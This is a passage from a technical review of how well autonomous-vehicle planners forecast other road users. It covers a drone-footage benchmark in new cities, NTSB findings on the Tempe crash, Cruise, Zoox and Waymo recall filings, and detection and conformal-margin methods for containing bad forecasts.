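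3. Drone footage contains no self-driving car, so the planner takes the place of an ordinary one. Any car qualified if it exceeded 1 m/s at some point and its outline never overlapped another road user's. Each qualifying car became a separate scene.
4. They replayed the human driver's path in the simulator and discarded scenes in which it caused a collision, left the road or made too little progress. A reviewer then checked the remaining scenes and corrected routes where necessary.

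Drone footage includes people that recordings made from a car miss, such as someone hidden behind a van. When a simulation is built from a car's recordings, those missing people can't get in the simulated car's way if it leaves the recorded path, so the planner looks safer than it is.

But 1,182 scenes are not 1,182 independent tests. Neighbouring windows overlap, and two cars in the same window face the same crowd.

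### Looser limits for scoring

Under nuPlan's usual limits, the human drivers in these scenes scored about 65 out of 100. Canevaro and colleagues found that most of the lost points came from safe manoeuvres, such as passing close to people at low speed. They therefore lowered the minimum time to collision from 1 to 0.5 seconds, allowed harder braking and acceleration, and gave cars more room to drive against the traffic direction. They also let cars leave the drivable area by up to 3 m instead of 0.3 m. With these limits, the human drivers scored about 90.

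The change to the drivable area is the most questionable, because 3 m is more than the width of a car. A related test suggests that this change affects the results. *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Canevaro's, converted 411 scenes from the same footage and mentions no loosened limits. Diffusion Planner stayed within the drivable area in about 49% of those scenes, compared with 98% of Canevaro's scenes under the looser limit. The two teams selected their scenes differently, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

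The planners' scores on familiar scenes still use the usual limits. The losses reported below are therefore probably too small, if anything.

### Five planners and how they forecast

PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It follows the lane, generates several candidate paths with different speeds and sideways offsets, simulates them and picks the one with the best score. The simulation assumes that other road users keep their current velocity.

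*CaRL* describes three planners that learned by imitating recorded human drivers. PlanTF, a transformer, forecasts other road users and outputs one path for the car. PLUTO also forecasts others, but it proposes several paths and uses the simulation and scoring stage of PDM-Closed to choose one. Diffusion Planner refines random noise into a plan for the car and forecasts for its neighbours together.

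CaRL learned to drive by trial and error, with rewards for good results (reinforcement learning). It turns a picture of the surroundings directly into steering and acceleration. The picture shows the speed of other vehicles and a line for where each would go at constant velocity. Any further prediction, such as that a driver is about to give way, would be implicit.

The three imitation planners thus have learned forecasts of other road users, while PDM-Closed and CaRL have only the simplest explicit ones.

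### Similar scores at home, very different ones away

The table gives the scores with replayed traffic, on a scale from 0 to 100. The familiar scenes are 1,118 test scenes from nuPlan's own cities. The last two columns show how often, in the new scenes, the car caused a collision and how often it made less than 20% of the human driver's progress.

| Planner | Familiar scenes | New scenes | Munich only | At-fault collision | Too little progress |
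|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 96.39 | 90.71 | 90.00 | 0% | 0.2% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 48.07 | 57.02 | 10.8% | 33.3% |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 29.24 | 14.0% | 47.6% |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 45.57 | 11.0% | 47.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 21.50 | 21.1% | 36.7% |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 57.59 | 10.8% | 8.6% |

PDM-Closed, PLUTO and CaRL score within about one point of each other on familiar scenes, but on the new ones CaRL is 24.5 points ahead of PDM-Closed and almost 36 ahead of PLUTO. A good score in nuPlan's own cities is therefore a poor guide to how well a planner will perform elsewhere.

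CaRL's lead comes largely from the parking area in Sindelfingen, which supplies 41% of the scenes. CaRL scored 73.51 there, PDM-Closed 27.22 and PLUTO 11.94. Across the scenes from the other four cities, CaRL averaged 71.9 and PDM-Closed 62.8, which cuts the lead to about nine points. In Munich, where pedestrians dominate, the two scored almost the same. CaRL transfers best overall, but these results don't show that it handles crowds better than a rule-based planner.

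### Cars that stall and cars that collide

An at-fault collision and too little progress both score zero, so a planner that waits for 15 seconds gets the same overall score as one that hits a pedestrian.

PDM-Closed fails mostly by making too little progress, which it did in a third of the new scenes, three times as many as it had collisions in. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that it gives up progress without compromising safety. That is fair compared with the other planners, but it caused collisions nearly six times as often in the new scenes as in familiar ones, where *CaRL* reports a rate of 1.9%.

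Stalling also makes a planner look safer, because a stationary car isn't at fault if someone hits it. PDM-Closed made about half as much progress as the human drivers and CaRL made 83% as much, yet they caused collisions equally often, so CaRL caused fewer collisions relative to its progress.

Diffusion Planner collides most, in about one scene in five, and also stalls slightly more often than the rule-based PDM-Closed. PLUTO, another imitation planner, causes hardly more collisions than PDM-Closed, probably because it uses a final check taken from that planner. Imitation planners are therefore not always less safe or less cautious than rule-based ones.

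Results were also mixed in individual scenes. In a right turn through a crowd, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed kept driving and collided, PLUTO and CaRL yielded, and PlanTF hardly moved. When parked vehicles blocked the lane, most planners stayed behind them, but CaRL passed them in the opposite lane.

### How much of this is a forecasting problem?

Some of the failures look like forecasting errors. None of the planners predicted the movement of a bus well, so they stopped in awkward places. Several turned left without allowing for oncoming traffic. Other failures have little to do with forecasting. Diffusion Planner froze on an empty road, and better forecasting would not help a car stuck behind a parked van, because the car has to be allowed to cross the centre line.

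The results by city also suggest more than one cause. Diffusion Planner scored 26.57 on the main road in Berlin, only five points more than in Munich, so dense crowds can't be its only difficulty. It scored just 36.80 in San Francisco, so German driving habits can't be the only difficulty either. The planners faced new road layouts, more pedestrians, local habits, and maps and tracks from a different source all at once. Canevaro and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the effects of layout, crowding and local habits.

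The interPlan benchmark helps a little in separating the effect of pedestrians from that of an unfamiliar city, because it alters nuPlan scenes by hand but keeps the same cities. Yu and colleagues report that Diffusion Planner scored 52.90 on interPlan overall, but only 26.20 in scenes where pedestrians step into the road unexpectedly. Unusual pedestrian behaviour can therefore cause a very low score even in a familiar city.

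The most direct test would be to give a planner everyone's true future movements and count the remaining failures. Canevaro and colleagues didn't do this, but Yu and colleagues did something similar in difficult scenes from nuPlan's own cities. They took a planner much like Diffusion Planner and steered its path away from other road users' true future positions. Its score for avoiding collisions rose only from 89.2 to 89.9, and the ride became much rougher. Perfect forecasts did little to help a planner that responded to them badly. Similarly, the oracle hadn't prevented collisions in the 2025 tests when it was used with the single-mode planner.

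*G2DP* itself uses forecasts in a different way. A separate network divides the surroundings into 25 cm squares and estimates, for every tenth of a second over the next three seconds, the probability $O$ that something will occupy each square. The cost of a square is

$$\psi = 0.95\,O + 0.05\,R ,$$

where $R$ is lower for squares near the route and further along it. Near the end of the process that turns noise into a path, the planner pushes the path away from squares with a high cost. In the difficult scenes, this raised the collision-avoidance score to 92.8, more than the true future positions had.

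On the 411 scenes from the drone footage, G2DP scored 81.3 for avoiding collisions and 74.9 for making progress, while Diffusion Planner scored 70.3 and 64.4. This suggests that better use of forecasts can help planners both avoid collisions and make progress in unfamiliar cities. However, the two planners also differ in other ways, and the team didn't test G2DP without its grid on these scenes.

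### What else could explain CaRL's results

The two planners without learned forecasts scored highest in replayed traffic, so such forecasts evidently didn't protect the imitation planners. But CaRL had other advantages, so the result doesn't show that forecasts are unimportant.

One possible explanation for CaRL's performance in new cities is its training reward. Canevaro and colleagues quote the familiar-scene scores of a version that *CaRL*'s developers had tuned for nuPlan. Its reward gives progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort the same relative weights as nuPlan's score. The untuned version scored 2.6 points lower on familiar scenes. CaRL was therefore trained on much the same criteria that it was later scored on in new cities, while the imitation planners were trained to resemble human drivers. This can't be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed chooses its paths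 by a similar score and still lost almost half its points.

CaRL's training also included recovering from its own mistakes. The benchmark's second part tests this by adding random errors to the car's steering and acceleration. One type of error persists for about half a second. At its strongest setting, it lowered CaRL's score on familiar scenes by 7 points and Diffusion Planner's by 37. The roads and recorded traffic were unchanged, so a planner can lose much of its score even when the people it has to forecast are the same.

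### When the simulated cars react

The results change considerably in nuPlan's reactive mode:

| Planner | Score, replayed traffic | Score, reactive cars | At-fault collision, reactive | Too little progress, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 90.71 | 71.63 | 21.8% | 0.2% |
| PDM-Closed | 48.07 | 49.95 | 9.9% | 32.2% |
| PlanTF | 34.00 | 49.44 | 16.2% | 24.8% |
| PLUTO | 36.74 | 63.03 | 10.7% | 17.4% |
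| Diffusion Planner | 37.49 | 49.39 | 28.0% | 9.9% |
| CaRL | 72.57 | 70.27 | 15.6% | 6.8% |

The human recording loses 19 points although the human path is the same. The driver chose that path in response to real cars, and the simulated cars soon end up in different places from the real ones. Suppose a driver pulled out because someone slowed down to let them in. The simulated car follows the centre of its lane and responds only to what is directly ahead, so it may keep going, and the recorded car can't react. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* also warns that these simulated reactions can be unnatural.

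 That paper, from 2025, introduced Flow Planner, a rival of Diffusion Planner.

The human recording's score also falls in nuPlan's own cities, from 96.39 to 82.02. *nuPlan-R* provides some evidence that the simulated cars cause this drop. In difficult nuPlan scenes with the same planner driving, the rate of collisions involving the controlled car was 2.33% with the usual reactive cars but 1.45% with cars that had learned their reactions from real traffic. Part of that improvement may come from the fact that *nuPlan-R* lets only the cars most involved with the controlled one react and replays the rest. In either case, a planner that matches the human recording's score in reactive traffic hasn't matched a human driver, who would have adapted to the other cars.

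The reactive cars also change how the planners rank. PLUTO gains 26 points and overtakes PDM-Closed, almost entirely because it stalls less. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the simulated cars leave it more room than real drivers did. Diffusion Planner stalls in 10% of scenes instead of 37%, but its collision rate rises to 28%, so its main fault changes from excessive caution to danger to others.

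nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists never react to the car, so the Munich scenes test whether a planner can find a gap in a crowd, not whether it can negotiate as drivers do in shared space. A simulated pedestrian may walk into the path of a car that edges forward, where a real one would have stopped, and none will wave a waiting car through. The benchmark may therefore overstate how often planners collide or stall in crowds, and it can't show which planner would do best among people who react.

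## Crashes and recalls in which a wrong forecast played a part

Wrong forecasts have contributed to several real-world collisions, one of them fatal. Most of what outsiders know about these collisions comes from recall filings.

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles on US roads must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a Part 573 report describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Driverless car companies own their fleets and update the software themselves, so the cars don't go back to a workshop. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the recall notice informed the public of an update that the company had begun installing two months earlier.

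The companies write these reports, so they choose which details to give and how to describe the cause. The police or a federal agency also made their own inquiries in only some of the cases below.

### What it costs to brake late

Many wrong forecasts do their harm by delaying the brakes. A car at speed $v$ that waits for a time $\tau$ and then brakes at a steady deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

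$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. The table assumes firm braking at 6 m/s²:

| Speed | Braking distance | Added by each half second of delay | Impact speed after a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10 m | 5.6 m | 18 mph |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 27 m | 9 m | 23 mph |

The last column is for a car that would have stopped just short of an obstacle if it had braked at once. When it brakes late, it hits the obstacle at a speed of $\sqrt{2av\tau}$. This speed is surprisingly high because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. At 40 mph, braking half a second late can mean hitting the obstacle at 23 mph.

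### Tempe: a pedestrian whose track kept restarting

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the car's data that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 m away.

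The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software made its forecasts:

1. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
2. It gave the object a goal to match. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally continue along that lane.
3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to generate several possible paths.

Whenever the classification changed, however, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It also gave no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, though the software could extend their observed motion for as long as it kept recognising them as pedestrians. It never recognised this woman as one:

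| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and continuing along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
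| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.2 seconds before impact no forecast showed her crossing fully into the car's path. A constant-velocity forecast based on her whole track would probably have shown it much earlier. The fault therefore lay more in what the rest of the software passed to the forecaster than in the forecaster's accuracy. Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such a fault because they usually supply an unbroken track with a fixed label.

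By the time the forecast was right, the car was about 22 m away and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. The car needed about 42 m to stop within those limits. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 48 m away, would have been just early enough for it to stop.

The car then made little use of the remaining distance. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

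Even without the delay, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, by a rough calculation, because of a limit on how quickly its braking could increase. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

Forecasting was one of several causes. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company rarely checked on its operators, and some months before the crash it had cut the number in each car from two to one.

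After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time. This shows that the changes would have prevented this crash, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle unfamiliar situations.

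### Expecting the wrong manoeuvre

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) contains Cruise's account of a June 2022 crash. A car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software forecast that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. An emergency feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other car then left its lane, continued straight and hit the Cruise car near the right rear wheel.

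The lane markings supported the forecast that the other car would turn right, but its speed was evidence against it. Taking a turn with a 10 m radius at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of 32 m/s², more than three times the acceleration due to gravity and far beyond what tyres can provide. The driver would first have had to slow to perhaps 15 mph. The software may have assumed the driver would slow down, but someone already going 15 mph over the limit could not be relied on to obey the lane markings.

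Braking was not a safe default either. It would have kept the two cars apart if the other car had turned right, but the other car went straight, and stopping left the Cruise car in its path. A planner that uses several modes would at least have had to compare the two outcomes before choosing.

The police report put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise counted one such event in over 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. It suspended these turns, reduced the area where its cars drove, and then installed new software on all 80 affected vehicles in July. Cruise said the update improved prediction "in various ways" and determined that a car running it would have taken a different path and avoided the collision.

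Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a similar mistake after a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. One of its empty robotaxis was approaching a passenger car that was edging out of a driveway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the defect was that the robotaxi might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed down and steered right, but the other car stopped in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi then braked hard but still hit it. No one was injured.

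The robotaxi presumably steered right to pass behind the other car once that car had moved across. The forecast error was therefore dangerous because the planner relied on it to choose this manoeuvre. If the robotaxi had braked in its lane instead, the same error might have delayed it by only a few seconds.

The word "confident" also suggests that the software gave too little probability to the other car stopping. minADE and minFDE would not necessarily reflect this error, because they are calculated without each mode's probability.

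Zoox found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Two days after the collision, it resumed driverless service in areas where its vehicles stayed below that speed. A speed threshold makes sense because a slower car has more time to correct a wrong forecast, but the danger doesn't begin suddenly at 40 mph. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 24 m to stop from 38 mph, only 3 m less than from 40 mph. The exact threshold probably depends on the situations that Zoox simulated.

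Zoox updated the software on its 270 vehicles within nine days of the collision. In a public statement quoted by Quartz, Zoox described the other car as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. In the recall filing, it instead described a vehicle that "incrementally encroaches", and vehicles that creep forward and eventually stop. Wrongly predicting that a car will keep going is more understandable when the car is moving fast than when it is creeping.

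### Vehicles that don't move as expected

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections connected by a joint. Cruise describes the sequence in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023):

1. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one.
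3. The bus slowed down.
4. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would take the rear section with it.
5. The car began braking too late.

The rear section of the bus was in full view and slowing. A constant-velocity forecast, recalculated several times a second from that section's measured speed, would have reflected the change. A forecaster that uses the fact that the back of a bus follows the front should usually do better than one that doesn't, but this one did worse because it relied on an outdated estimate of the front section, which was no longer in view.

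Cruise traced the problem to a software release from 12 January, ten weeks before the collision. Another update, two days after the collision, corrected it on all 300 vehicles.

Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that two of its cars made contact with the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that next lane and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later the second Waymo car touched the pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed. There were no injuries, and neither Waymo car was carrying passengers.

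Waymo attributed the wrong forecast to a lasting mismatch between the directions in which the towed pickup and the vehicle towing it were facing. One likely explanation is that Waymo's software relied on the direction the pickup was facing. Vehicles normally travel in line with their bodies, but this one faced one way and moved another. A forecast based only on its measured velocity might well have been nearly right.

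The roundabout tests show that constant-velocity forecasts are far too crude for general use. But the pedestrian in Tempe, the bus and the pickup were all moving in fairly simple ways, and in each case the software seems to have replaced good evidence of that motion with an assumption about how such an object behaves. Such assumptions make forecasts more accurate on average but can fail badly in cases nobody anticipated.

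The second contact in Phoenix also shows a weakness of fleets. Cars with the same software share its flaws, so after one collides, the others remain at risk until the company installs a fix, though the same fix works for all of them. Waymo began its update nine days after the contacts and had finished updating the 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

### Braking when no collision was coming

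A forecast can also cause a crash by predicting danger where there is none. In March 2025, Zoox recalled its software because its vehicles could brake hard unnecessarily in two situations (Claims Journal, *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue*, 2025). The first was just after a traffic light turned green, if a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The second was when a motorcyclist or cyclist came up quickly from behind and the software wrongly predicted a collision.

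Braking by Zoox vehicles contributed to two collisions in April 2024, according to the chronology that Zoox sent to NHTSA. In Las Vegas, a Zoox test vehicle braked for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. The motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up fast behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software predicted a collision and braked, and the braking contributed to a collision.

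Only the San Francisco case clearly involved a wrong forecast. In Las Vegas, the software may have forecast the cyclist's movements correctly and then reacted too strongly.

Zoox's preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the consequences minor. NHTSA required the company to hand over data on hard braking and analysed it independently. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, twice as many as the chronology describes. All four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Claims that rest only on the company's account therefore warrant caution.

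Zoox had already installed corrected software on its test vehicles in July 2024 and on its robotaxis that November. It reported no cases after April 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation on 31 March 2025.

Simulated tests could easily miss this kind of harm. If a planner causes a rear-end collision by braking for an imaginary danger, nuPlan's fault rules don't count the collision against it, though it loses some marks for comfort and perhaps for progress. The motorcyclists' cases also show why engineers can't make a car safe just by having it brake at every possible conflict. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent needless braking, but in Tempe it left the car almost no time to brake for a real danger.

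### The recalls of 2026

Waymo's and Zoox's more recent recalls have mostly concerned failures other than wrong forecasts. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), Waymo says its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (July 2026), Zoox says its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Neither company mentions prediction in its description of the defect.

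Waymo's freeway recalls are easy to mistake for forecasting failures. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from June, the company lists 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones, one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, and recalls 3,871 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, and a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has taken its cars off freeways while it works on a permanent fix.

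In these cases, the software was wrong about the road itself, and even a perfect forecast of every nearby car would not have shown that a lane was closed. In the June filing, Waymo gives two explanations for cars driving between cones: a failure to recognise the construction zone and too much priority for avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A wrong forecast could have contributed by making such a hazard look worse than it was, but Waymo doesn't mention this.

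A second recall in November resembles the bus collision more closely. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. As with the front of the bus, the car had to act on earlier information about something it could no longer see. But it needed to know whether the officer's instruction still applied, not where the officer would walk.

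A defect described as a failure to respond may include a wrong forecast, so these recalls don't show that companies have solved forecasting. The causes of some crashes are also still unknown. In November, NHTSA and the NTSB were still investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### How much a clean test proves

Errors this rare are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose each trial has the same probability $p$ of failure and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

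$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A forecaster and planner that completed 50 scenes without a failure, the number of scenes Bouzidi and colleagues used for each combination, could therefore still fail in 6% of scenes. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in 123,560, the figure from Cruise's left turns, a company would need about 370,000 trials without a failure.

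Cruise's figure of one failure in 123,560 turns is imprecise because it rests on a single event. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of turns, or one failure in 26,000 turns.

Running 370,000 trials is feasible in simulation. At 15 seconds each, they total about 1,540 hours of driving, which a company can split among many computers. Making the trials realistic and independent is much harder. Canevaro and colleagues' scenes, for example, overlapped, so they were not independent. A simulator also can't reveal a problem with pickups towed backwards at an angle if none of its scenes contains one, no matter how many scenes it runs.

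Street trials are realistic, but they aren't independent either. A count of failures per million miles would treat the two collisions in Phoenix as separate events, although the same pickup and software flaw caused both. Each software update also weakens the earlier evidence. Even if Cruise's cars had followed many articulated buses without a collision before January 2023, that record would have been weak evidence about the version that hit one that March.

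Cruise determined that its July 2022 software would have avoided the June collision, but that finding covers only one event. By the same formula, proving that the new software failed less often than the old one would have taken hundreds of thousands of left turns. Companies can't wait for that before correcting a known fault, but their statements that a problem "would not recur" rest on an analysis of the fault rather than a measured failure rate.

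### Rare errors and lower crash rates

Recall filings describe failures in detail but seldom report how much driving went well. Waymo had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, when it reported the two contacts with the pickup. It said its research found that its vehicles had significantly fewer police-reported and injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities. According to Rivers, the company has more recently put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

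Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they depend on finding human driving that matches its cars' routes and conditions, but nothing in the filings contradicts them. Apart from the Tempe crash, where a distracted operator was supposed to be supervising a system still in development, none of the collisions described here killed anyone. Human drivers also misjudge whether an oncoming car will turn, but nobody files public reports on those errors. The recalls therefore don't show that driverless cars forecast worse than people do.

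A low crash rate doesn't show that a vehicle's forecasts are good, because the rate also depends on cautious speeds, emergency braking and other drivers getting out of the way. Crash rates leave out forecasting errors that ended in a near miss.

The collisions are also too few to compare different kinds of road. All of them happened on city streets, in situations that NGSIM's freeway recordings don't contain, such as a left turn across traffic or a car emerging from a driveway. But the fleets did most of their driving on city streets, and Uber's tests in Tempe excluded highways, so forecasting errors on freeways would have had far fewer chances to cause a collision.

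## Detecting and containing bad forecasts on the road

The companies in these recalls corrected their software after a collision. A car could also limit the harm from a bad forecast while driving, by detecting that a scene is unlike the forecaster's training data, keeping a margin based on the forecaster's past errors, or planning for the worst that other road users might reasonably do.

### Forecasting the past

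A car can't check a forecast until the future arrives, but it already knows how the last few seconds turned out. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, use those seconds to detect distribution shift:

1. They take a trained forecaster and freeze its encoder, the part that turns a track and its surroundings into a set of numbers. The normal forecasts therefore stay the same.
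2. They split each observed track into two halves and stretch both to the lengths the network expects.
3. They train a second decoder to forecast the later half from the earlier one.
4. On the road, the system compares this forecast with what the road user actually did and calculates the negative log-likelihood, $\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$.
5. It then calculates how sharply $\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$ would change if the numbers entering the decoder's last layer, $h$, changed slightly. The size of this gradient is the warning score:

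$$S=\lVert\nabla_{h}\,\mathcal L_{\text{past}}\rVert_2 .$$

De Vita and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Test | Cases to detect | Gradient score | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | New cities, rain, sleet and snow | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Argoverse 1 | Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
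| Argoverse 1 | Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Argoverse 1 | Fast vehicles | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Simulated merge | Collision in one second | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulated intersection | Collision in one second | 96.1% | 67.9% |
| Simulated roundabout | Collision in one second | 95.8% | 91.1% |

Shifts contains recordings from six places in Russia, Israel and the United States. The gradient matters on this dataset, because using $\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$ itself as the score gives only 51%. But the test measures whether a scene comes from a new place or new weather, not whether the forecast was wrong, and a straight street in a new city may be easy to forecast.

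De Vita and colleagues removed one kind of motion from the Argoverse training data and tested whether the gradient-based score could detect it. The results varied between training runs, and the removed motions often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern the method relies on. The team suspects that training went badly because so many tracks were missing. A car that treats only large gradients as a warning would miss such cases.

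In the simulator, the detector was trained on 10,000 collision-free drives and tested on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a collision. Its high scores show that it can recognise an approaching collision, but not that it would recognise an unfamiliar roundabout.

### What an alarm is worth

A planner can respond to an alarm by slowing down, leaving more room or switching to a simpler way of driving. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), for example, includes a safe fallback controller for unfamiliar situations. De Vita and colleagues didn't connect their alarm to the planner, so they haven't shown that it prevents collisions.

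Their detector runs in only 3 to 4 milliseconds, but a warning one second before impact leaves little time to act. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop for a stationary obstacle one second ahead only at speeds of 12 m/s (43 km/h) or less. If it takes half a second to start braking, the limit falls to 6 m/s. A one-second warning may therefore be enough inside a small roundabout, but not on most approach roads.

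False alarms are the larger problem. Suppose that the scores of safe and dangerous drives follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 95.8% would catch about 79% of dangerous drives at a threshold that flags 5% of safe ones. A detector with an AUROC of 71% would catch only about 19%. If one drive in 10,000 is heading for a collision, even the better detector would raise more than 600 false alarms for each correct one. A real car would also check the score several times a second, giving it more chances to be wrong.

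Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the car responds to them. Easing off the accelerator delays the trip slightly, while braking hard can cause a rear-end collision, as Zoox's recall showed. In an unfamiliar city, the alarm might sound almost constantly, so the car would drive slowly everywhere.

### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a forecaster's past errors into a margin around each new forecast. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built it into a planner. They first run the forecaster on $K$ recorded cases that it wasn't trained on, called calibration cases, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the radius $C$ is the $p$-th smallest error, where

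$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

The planner then keeps the car at least $C$ away from each forecast position, in addition to any normal safety distance.

Suppose that nine earlier three-second forecasts had errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.5 m (the numbers are invented), and that the team accepts a 20% chance of a miss. Then $p=\lceil 10\times0.8\rceil=8$, and the radius is the eighth error, 1.4 m. If the next case comes from the same kind of traffic, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the new ranking. The chance that it falls in the first eight is 80%, so

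$$P\big(\lVert y-\hat y\rVert\le C\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

This argument works for any forecaster, though a poor one gets a large radius. A stricter target needs more data. For a 95% target, $p$ would be 10, but there is no tenth error, so the formula gives an infinite radius. Reaching 95% with a finite radius takes at least 19 calibration cases.

The 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine errors the team might have collected. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for the coverage of a particular set. It implies that one in ten sets of nine errors would produce a radius that covers less than about 63% of new cases. Coverage varies much less between larger sets.

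Protecting a whole drive requires a wider margin than protecting a single forecast. Lindemann and colleagues divide the accepted failure probability by the number of planning steps. In their test, a 5% limit over 30 steps meant that the margin had to cover the forecast error at each step 99.83% of the time. With 1,500 calibration cases, the margin was therefore the second-largest error in the set.

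They tested the planner in the CARLA simulator, at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs, which is within the 5% limit. But the guarantee doesn't strictly cover this test, because the team used the smallest of several calculated radii and let the planner cut into the margin when it would otherwise have found no plan.

### A highway radius at a roundabout

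The ranking argument fails if the new case comes from different traffic than the calibration cases. On highways, conformal prediction brought the share of true positions inside the forecast regions close to the 95% target in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026).

The same margin could be far too small at a roundabout. In the earlier worked example, a 4 m radius around a three-second constant-velocity forecast would contain the car on the highway curve, but the car at the roundabout would be 14 m outside it.

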